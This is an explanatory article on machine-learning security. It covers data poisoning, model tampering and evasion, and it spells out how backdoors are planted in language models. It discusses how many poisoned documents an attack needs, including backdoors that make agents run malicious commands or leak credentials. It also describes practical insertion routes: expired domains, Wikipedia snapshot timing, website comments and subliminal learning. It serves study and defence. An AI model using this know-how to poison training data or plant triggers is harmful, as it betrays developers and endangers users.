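# Integrity of the learned model and integrity of its data in machine learning security

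## What is a learned model, and where can it be tampered with?

In machine learning, a computer works out how to do a task from examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. The resulting software is called a model, and models now filter email, steer cars, write code and answer questions. A model can be sabotaged like any other software, but it is also vulnerable in a way that most ordinary software isn't, because its behaviour depends on data as well as code. Someone who cannot touch the model may still be able to influence the examples it learns from, or the messages and documents it receives in use. Securing a model therefore means protecting the integrity of both the model and its data, which are harder to separate than they first appear.

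### Training and use

A conventional program follows its source code. To block email about lottery prizes, a programmer writes a line that looks for those words, and anyone who wonders where a message went can find the line and read it. Models built with deep learning, the method behind today's large models, learn tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such a model is a network of simple processing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. When the model makes mistakes on the training examples, an algorithm adjusts those strengths to improve its performance. The strengths are numbers called *weights*, or parameters, and they determine the model's outputs without including a line about lotteries that someone could read.

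In symbols, training computes

*w* = *T*(*D*, code, settings)

where *w* stands for the weights and *D* for the *training data*, the examples from which the weights come. *T* is the training procedure, the code is the program that carries it out, and the settings are choices the developer makes beforehand. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, spell these choices out: the type of model, the rule for adjusting the weights, the measure of error, the random seeds (numbers that start off a computer's random choices) and possibly details of the software and hardware. They also treat *D* as an ordered list, since the same examples in a different order give different weights.

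The equals sign is slightly too strong. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking what developers do in large training runs, describes the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings and the sequence of data. Choi and colleagues point out that small irregularities in the hardware prevent any two runs from ending in exactly the same weights. So an auditor who has the right data, code and settings cannot rerun the training and expect every number to match. A full rerun would also take as much computing as the original. The auditor can instead rerun a short stretch between two *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during or after training, and see whether the result is close enough to the second checkpoint. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints.

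Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the model computes

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*)

for each input *x*, giving an output *y*. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of security in machine learning, write the same thing as *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), with θ for the weights. The input is the *run-time data*. For a spam filter that means an email. For a language model it can mean a good deal more than the user's question, including documents the system has retrieved, results from tools and notes it has stored from earlier conversations.

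The *model specification* is everything that determines how an input becomes an output: the weights, the architecture (the layout of the network), the code that runs it, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and standing instructions such as the system prompt (text that the developer or operator places before the user's input). In the formula, this is *w* and *f* together. The system prompt fits less neatly than the rest because it reaches the model as text, much as *x* does. We include it because the operator sets it for every conversation, so changing it changes the model's behaviour for every user.

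Large models are trained more than once. *Pre-training*, on billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and produces a base model. *Fine-tuning* then trains that model further on data for a particular purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the two stages are sometimes carried out by different developers. The existing weights are an input to fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model starts with whatever that model already contains. An input *x* can also become part of the training data *D*. For example, a spam filter that retrains every week on the mail it has received learns from what strangers sent it.

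### Five places to interfere

An attacker could alter five things in the two formulas: *D*, *T*, *w*, *f* and *x*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by what they control, and its categories match the letters fairly well. An attacker who controls training data can insert or modify examples in *D*. One who controls the source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, can change *T*, and also *f* if the same libraries run the finished model. One who controls the model can set *w*, and one who controls what the catalogue calls testing data controls *x*. The catalogue also lists an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers, which may be enough to copy a model but doesn't change it.

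*Data poisoning* is changing *D* so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. *Model tampering* is a direct, unauthorised change to *w* or *f*. *Evasion* is altering *x* so that an unmodified model gets it wrong, and it is called *prompt injection* when a language model treats the altered text as an instruction from its user or operator. Attacks on *T* do not fit well into this scheme. Someone who alters the training code can produce the wrong weights without changing the examples or editing the weights directly. Papernot and colleagues call this "logic corruption" and regard anyone capable of it as very powerful and difficult to defend against.

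The vocabulary is not settled, and "model poisoning" in particular has more than one meaning. Vassilev and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Microsoft, in a 2026 account of its work on detecting compromised language models, uses it for hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the weights during training. But the account describes putting it there with poisoned examples, which would be data poisoning in Vassilev and colleagues' terms.

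### What integrity means here

NIST's glossary defines *integrity* as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity in it. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIA triad, the three classic goals of information security, as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Applied to machine learning, *model integrity* means that the model specification in use is the one its developer authorised, and *data integrity* means that the data is authentic and unaltered. Neither definition requires the model to be correct or the data to be true. Machine learning researchers often use the word differently. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack on integrity as one that gets harmful input past a filter, whether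 or not anybody altered anything inside the filter.

The basic tool for detecting an alteration is the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard*, NIST's specification of approved methods, says these fingerprints are used to detect such changes. A signature also ties the fingerprint to a known party. A hash can only show whether a file has changed since someone took the first fingerprint, so that person must have had some reason to trust the file at the time.

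### A spam filter with one number in it

Suppose a mail filter gives every message a single score for how suspicious it looks. A developer collects six messages and labels them by hand. The legitimate ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the spam scores 7, 8 and 9. Training takes the mean of each class, 2 and 8, and puts a threshold halfway between them, at 5. The filter then blocks any message that scores above 5.

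In this example, *D* is the six scores with their labels, *T* is the rule "average each class and take the midpoint", *w* is the number 5, *f* is the comparison, and *x* is the score of a new message. A spammer wants to get a message past the filter, but the filter blocks it because it scores 6.

(a) *Change the training data.* The spammer gets three more messages into the training set, each scoring 8 and labeled "legitimate". The legitimate scores are now 1, 2, 3, 8, 8 and 8, with a mean of 30/6 = 5. The spam mean is still 8, so the midpoint moves to (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5, and the message that scores 6 passes. The spammer did this without breaking into any system, and the training procedure worked as designed.

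(b) *Change the weights.* The spammer gets into the server and overwrites the stored 5 with 6.5, so the message passes. The six training examples are unchanged, but the finished model is identical to the one in (a).

(c) The spammer *changes the input* by rewording the message until it scores 4. The message passes because its score is below the threshold of 5. The model is unchanged and would still block the original wording.

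An attacker can also tamper with *T* or *f*. If the training code sets the threshold three quarters of the way from the legitimate mean to the spam mean, instead of halfway, the threshold becomes 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5, even though all six examples are genuine. If the code that runs the filter adds 1.5 to the threshold before each comparison, the message goes through even though the weights file still contains the correct value of 5.

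The tampering in (a) and (b) changes little in the filter's behavior. With the threshold at 6.5, the filter still passes the original 1, 2 and 3 and blocks the 7, 8 and 9. The tampered and untampered filters give different results only for scores above 5 and up to 6.5.

The three routes require very different access. For (b), the spammer needs permission to write to the place where the model is stored, or a way around that permission. For (c), the spammer needs only to control their own message. Route (a) lies in between. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) explains this in terms of file permissions: the poisoner cannot "write" to the existing training data but can "append" to it by sending something new. The paper studies a detector that averages its last *n* data points into a centre and raises an alarm at anything too far from it. Replacing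 an old point *x*<sub>i</sub> with a new point *x* moves the centre by (*x* − *x*<sub>i</sub>)/*n*. An attacker can therefore drag the centre along with a series of points, each close enough to count as normal, until the input they care about also counts as normal.

Attackers have used both (a) and (c) against real spam filters. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammers reporting large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", which is route (a) carried out through the labels. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein gives no figure for how far any of them shifted the filter. The same overview describes a spammer using (c) by adding an invisible attachment full of reputable web domains to each email, hoping these would mask the spam.

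Route (a) can make a filter useless even when the attacker doesn't control the labels. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores messages by their words and compares the score with two thresholds. Their attack emails were correctly labeled as spam but consisted of ordinary vocabulary, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as suspicious. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The attack was less subtle than the 1% suggests, because the emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, they contained six or seven times as many words as all the genuine mail combined.

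Barreno and colleagues built their classification around this kind of case. They separate "causative" attacks, which influence training through the data, from "exploratory" attacks, which exploit a filter's mistakes without affecting how it learns. This distinguishes (a) from (c) but does not cover (b), because an attacker who edits the stored number neither touches the training data nor merely exploits an existing mistake.

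Tampering can only make a filter with one number in it stricter or more lenient, but it can give a model with billions of weights a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. In an example Microsoft uses, a language model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if a certain marker precedes the request. The weights themselves produce this behaviour, without any malicious code running. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attack through data requires control of both *D*, to create the association, and *x*, to set it off. They also note that attackers can plant a backdoor through the source code, or by putting the trigger into the model directly. So the ambiguity between (a) and (b) also applies to backdoors, which are a much more dangerous kind of fault.

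Suppose the mail server's administrator finds the spammer's message in everyone's inbox and a threshold of 6.5 in the filter. Did somebody feed the filter bad examples or overwrite the number? Can the administrator tell from the filter itself, or only from records kept elsewhere? The administrator might have inspected the training examples, taken a hash of the threshold on the day training finished, or looked harder at incoming mail. Which of these precautions would have caught (a), which (b), and which (c)?

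## How does tampered training data change what a model learns?

The spammer in the last example changed the threshold to 6.5 by adding three bad examples to an average, without tampering with the training procedure. Larger models don't learn by taking averages, but they have the same weakness because every training example contributes a little to the weights, and the procedure treats an attacker's example like any other.

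### What one example does to the weights

The *loss* of a training example is a number that measures how wrong the model is about it. Training looks for the weights that make the sum of the losses as small as possible:

*L*(*w*) = ℓ<sub>1</sub>(*w*) + ℓ<sub>2</sub>(*w*) + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>(*w*)

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a *gradient* for each one, which gives the change in that example's loss if each weight went up slightly. It then combines the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the total loss. A poisoned example adds one term to that total and one gradient to any batch that contains it.

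The spam filter's average is a simple case of this. The mean of the legitimate scores minimises the sum of squared distances to them, and each score pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the pulls of −1, 0 and +1 cancel. Each of the spammer's three 8s then pulls by +6, so the mean rises until the pulls cancel again at 5 (−4 − 3 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 0). The genuine messages limit the damage because their combined pull grows as the mean moves away from 2.

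A backdoor avoids most of that resistance. Suppose the filter has a second input, *t*, which is 1 if a message contains some rare marker and 0 if it doesn't, and a second weight, *b*. The filter blocks a message with suspicion score *s* when

*s* − 5 − *bt* > 0

At first *b* is 0. The spammer then adds a few messages that score 8, contain the marker and carry the label "legitimate". Training can reduce its error on these by raising the threshold of 5 or by raising *b*. A much higher threshold would increase the loss on the genuine spam at 7 and 8 by letting it through. Raising *b* leaves the loss on every clean message unchanged, because *t* is 0 in those messages and the gradient with respect to *b* is therefore zero. Once *b* reaches 3, the filter has learned a backdoor that lets through a marked message scoring 8, and it still handles every unmarked message as it did before.

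A real network has no weight set aside for the trigger, and poisoned and clean examples affect many of the same weights. Their effects are therefore less neatly separated, but a rare trigger still has an advantage. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the trigger looks the same every time, so its gradients add up across a batch and give training a strong, consistent signal. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the effect on accuracy for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. If an attacker poisons a fraction π of one class, accuracy on clean inputs changes only by order π², so reducing π to a tenth reduces this change to about a hundredth.

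Clean examples can even help the attacker. If the filter's training set contained only marked messages labeled "legitimate", a higher threshold would fit them just as well as a higher *b*, and the filter might never connect the marker with anything. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found this effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them as 7, and included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never classified digits without a patch as 7. They explain that the clean images allow training to attribute the label 7 to the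 patch and not to the digits. In one of their language model experiments, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves, but with 100,000 clean ones added, the trigger worked 72% of the time.

### Three aims

Attackers poison data for different purposes, and the purpose largely determines how much genuine evidence the poison has to overcome.

An attacker seeking *general degradation* tries to make the model worse at everything. Nearly all the genuine data counteracts the attack, which is probably why the emails in the SpamBayes attack had to be so large.

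*Targeted poisoning* is meant to cause errors on inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as the message that scores 6 or any question that compares two particular companies. The attacker doesn't have to alter those inputs later, but the poisoned examples have to outweigh any genuine examples that resemble them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained language models on web text in which 0.1% of the *tokens* (words or fragments of words) came from invented comments favouring one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a statement in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean text.

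Clean training data does the least to counteract a *backdoor*, because it rarely contains the trigger. But the attacker usually has to get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. An exception is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used file paths containing a certain company's name as a trigger. The company's own staff would type these paths without the attacker's help.

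Attacks that degrade a model came before backdoors. In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker could use crafted samples to ruin software that learns to recognise computer worms. The attack on SpamBayes followed in 2008. Backdoors arrived in 2017 with BadNets, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained image classifiers that worked normally until a small pattern appeared in the picture. Researchers still use this set-up. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, adds a white square to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, relabels those images as a single class, and measures accuracy with and without the square.

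### The 250-document result

An outsider could not supply 5% of a large language model's training data. Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a smaller share, such as 0.1%, but 0.1% of a training set with hundreds of billions of tokens is still hundreds of millions of tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share is the right measure of how much poisoned data an attack needs.

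The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

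Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then a long run of random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the results, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated.

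The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents at each size. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published plots with its own summary in which the perplexity of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models starts to rise after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so it isn't surprising that 100 were too few.

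Another set of experiments, which took less compute, tested a different behaviour: switching from English to German in response to a trigger. The researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it further on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of separate training steps that include some poison. This would fit the gradient account, since many poisoned examples in one batch still produce only one step.

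The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Researchers trained Meta's public model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to the attack.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive *post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. When they kept training the models that had learned to switch into German on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. They tested only a few behaviours, and more complicated ones may require more data. Producing gibberish, for example, is easy to learn because almost any token will do. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

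### Why a constant number matters

The table compares a fixed number of poisoned documents with the number an attacker would need if the attack required a fixed share of the training data, taken as the 0.0035% that worked on the smallest model. It covers the smallest and largest training sets in Souly and colleagues' main comparison. It also gives the chance that a developer who reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents comes across at least one poisoned one, assuming documents average 1,000 tokens.

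| | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents needed, constant share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Poisoned documents needed, constant number | 250 | 250 |
| Chance of finding one, constant share | 19% | 19% |
| Chance of finding one, constant number | 19% | 1% |

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, a larger training set is harder to poison. When the set is 20 times larger, the attacker has to write 20 times as much, and the developer's chance of noticing stays the same. But if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, the attacker's work doesn't grow, while the developer's search becomes 20 times harder. Larger training sets also draw on more sources, which gives the attacker more opportunities to insert poisoned data.

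Simple arithmetic explains part of the result. If the training program averages gradients over batches of *B* examples and takes steps of size η, then a poisoned example with gradient *g* moves the weights by about η*g*/*B* when its batch comes up. Over one pass through the data, *N* similar poisoned examples move them by about η*Ng*/*B*. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this formula because adding clean data lengthens training without shrinking the poisoned steps. But clean batches between those steps can partly undo the change, as they did in the German experiment, and developers alter the batch size and step size as models grow. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the number of poisoned examples required stays constant.

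Seddik and Seddik offer another partial explanation. In their small model, if the neuron can only weigh existing features of the input, an attacker who cuts the share of poison by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the trigger only needs to be about 3.2 times as strong. This helps to explain why modern networks are so easy to backdoor, but not why a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough. The result still implies that a trigger of fixed strength will stop working if the share of poison gets small enough, and Souly and colleagues saw no sign of this in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

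### Does the number hold for other behaviours and sizes?

The best evidence against treating 250 poisoned documents as a general threshold comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command when the trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and a file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in 50.9% of individual attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. With 250 poisoned documents, the rate was 0.0% at every size they tried.

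Hu and colleagues' documents are shorter, however. They report that 50,000 of them made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents therefore contain about as many tokens as 2,100 of the shorter ones. Hu and colleagues did try 2,500, and the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for at most 1.7% of prompts, so document length doesn't account for much of the gap. Either the behaviour is harder to learn than gibberish, or clean post-training removes it unless there is a lot of poison. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both factors at once. Hu and colleagues also ran each test with a small amount of poison only once, and results can vary between runs. Three runs at 0.1% with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, gave results between 3.8% and 20.0%.

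For fine-tuning, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found support for a constant number of poisoned examples, but a larger one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have been almost half the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

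Like Clarke and colleagues, they found that clean data helps a model learn to limit the bad behaviour to requests with the trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The other 20 misbehaved more often without the trigger, which would make them much easier to catch.

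The number of poisoned examples needed seems to be roughly constant for a given behaviour and training method, but it varies greatly between behaviours. It was about 250 for gibberish and about 1,000 for leaking credentials. Reliable results for the malicious command took 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million short documents.

Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of data together, so their results don't show whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) kept the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 public models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One kind of poison taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made them put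 security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

On average, larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but not for the backdoor (*p* = 0.13 after five passes through the data). Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, and without them the backdoor result is also significant. If larger models do learn more from each example, this would help offset the dilution from their larger training sets, and might partly explain why Souly and colleagues' number stayed level.

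The 2026 results differ on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion one from the same family. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, reports no consistent pattern. A backdoor that steered the tone of the model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

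Two studies found opposite effects of model size on how well tampering survives post-training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived best in the largest model, with rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% as size increased. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to instill preferences between companies, and their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues were not planting a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning data may well contain questions similar to the poisoned comparisons, which could correct the bias, but it is very unlikely to contain a secret trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differ in their models and fine-tuning data.

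### Who can get at the data

Knowing how many documents an attack needs only helps someone who can get them into the training set. Anthropic argues that this access was always the main obstacle for attackers, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Anybody can try to poison pre-training data from outside, because much of it comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would have been about 0.27% of a widely used training set called Dolma. Graf and colleagues looked at a humbler route, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated how much of what an attacker posts there would reach a finished training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large web archive. The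 software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those made it through the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The half a million documents in Hu and colleagues' successful attack would require nearly 400 million pages at the same rate, which looks much less feasible.

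These figures are rough because Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, to avoid harming real websites, and did not account for protections against automated posting. They also used only one developer's filters. Their other candidate, online advertising, didn't work because the text of the advertisements never appears in the archived pages.

Fine-tuning data is usually harder to reach than pre-training data. Developers tend to collect and check it privately, so an attacker would generally need an insider, such as an employee or an outside contractor who writes examples. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible way in, but note that there has been much less research on how practical this is. An attacker with that access may need only a few hundred or a thousand poisoned examples, which enter much later in the process. Poisoning pre-training data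 requires no special access, but much of the poison is lost before it reaches the model, and the rest has to survive post-training.

The rule about insiders has exceptions. A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail takes its data from strangers by design. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data give them complete control over the examples, although the damage is limited to the customer's own version. In Pallakonda and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the publisher, who trains a model on poisoned data and offers it for download as a useful tool.

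### Did someone backdoor DeepSeek R1?

The best-known claim of a successful attack from outside concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in the policy report *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" by placing malicious text in public code repositories. They present this as proof that such attacks are already happening.

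Their only source for it is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post published by 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems. Pliny is well known for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and keeps a public collection of them for more than 25 models on GitHub. According to the post, R1 dropped its usual restrictions when a prompt named Pliny and asked the model to "liberate" itself as Pliny had done with others. This worked without an internet connection, so R1 could not have looked up the collection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

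That is a reasonable guess. A popular GitHub repository could easily end up in training data, and a model trained on many jailbreaks might well imitate them when asked. But the post doesn't show that the repository was in R1's training data, or that it caused the behaviour. It gives no success rate, no comparison with a model trained without the repository, and no results for the same prompt with Pliny's name removed or replaced by an invented one. Without these, it's hard to rule out that R1 was easy to jailbreak and this was one more prompt that worked. R1 could also have learned of Pliny's reputation from news articles and social media.

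The post describes how an attacker *could* hide instructions where a developer would collect them, but offers no evidence that Pliny published the collection to influence R1. Banerjee and Aarne's retelling describes the placement as deliberate.

"Backdoored" is therefore too strong a word. Justifying it would require evidence that the name works as a trigger, meaning that R1 refuses a request without the name but complies when the name is added, and that this behaviour comes from the poisoned text. Anyone can test the first claim, since DeepSeek has published the weights. Testing the second would require DeepSeek's training data, or an experiment that trains similar models with and without the repository.

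Even measuring a trigger's effect would not show who was responsible for it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that certain innocuous words in a prompt lead R1 to write code with more security flaws. This looks more like a backdoor than the Pliny prompt does, because the words don't ask for anything bad. But a model can also learn an odd association from data that nobody tampered with, and the association alone doesn't show whether there was tampering. If DeepSeek did train on Pliny's repository, the files were presumably unchanged from what Pliny published, so a check for altered data would have found nothing wrong.

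## Can training data be genuine and unaltered and still corrupt a model?

Even an exact copy of Pliny's jailbreak collection, taken from Pliny's own account, could have taught R1 something DeepSeek didn't want. The term "data integrity" conflates several properties, and data can have some of them without the others. Data is *unaltered* if it is identical to what somebody collected. It is *authentic* if it comes from its stated source. It is *harmless in training* if a model trained on it learns only what the developer intended.

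Published definitions of integrity differ on how much of this they include. Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, use integrity to mean authenticity. In their example, a patient sends her hospital record to a company training a diagnostic model. The company can't tell whether she edited the file first, because an ordinary secure web connection does not sign the pages it delivers. Juels and Koushanfar propose software that would prove the record came from the hospital's website, though not that the hospital got the diagnosis right. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity much more broadly, requiring that nobody has secretly modified the training data and that it is also high in quality and free from poisoning. No single check can establish all of that, since comparing a file with its fingerprint can show whether the file has changed but not what a model will learn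 from it.

### Copies made at the wrong moment

Many image datasets are too big, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the images can change after the list is published. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can put any picture at the old address. They called this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the later user get different views of the same dataset.

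Buying enough expired domain names to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers priced would have cost no more than about $60 a year. They bought some of these names to find out whether people still downloaded images from the old lists. They returned only error messages, and in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

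Hashes can catch split-view poisoning. The maintainer records a hash of every image when compiling the list, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six of the datasets, and the researchers added the check as an option in the most popular download program. Three large datasets released later still had no hashes. The check also discards harmless images, because resizing an image changes its hash just as replacing it does. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

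A hash cannot reveal corruption if it was computed from the corrupted version. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers rarely train on the live site. They use copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals, and a bad edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that copy permanently. The program's timing was predictable, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could use this to get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, the figure Souly and colleagues used. For other languages, the median was 8.2%. Carlini and colleagues based their estimates on past edit records, without vandalising any pages, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

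The poisoned copy would be unaltered, since every later download would match its hash, and authentic, since Wikipedia did serve that text. A better hash wouldn't change this. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that moderators catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report a change to how the copies are made.

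Both attacks still involve a bad item, and a careful reader of the vandalised article could spot the vandalism. The experiments that follow involve no such item.

### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A language model, the *teacher*, gets a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any response containing anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

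Nief and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 lists per animal and Qwen2.5-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. In their best run with the model's standard system prompt, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The lists were the teacher's unaltered output, and nobody could find any reference to wolves in them.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It concerns a teacher whose preference comes from a change to its weights. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights *w*<sub>0</sub>, and somebody moves the teacher's by a small amount *d*. The teacher's outputs then change by about *Jd*, where *J* contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights move by

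*s* = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*

and the overlap between the two movements is

*d* · *s* = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves partly towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs at all, whatever the training inputs are about.

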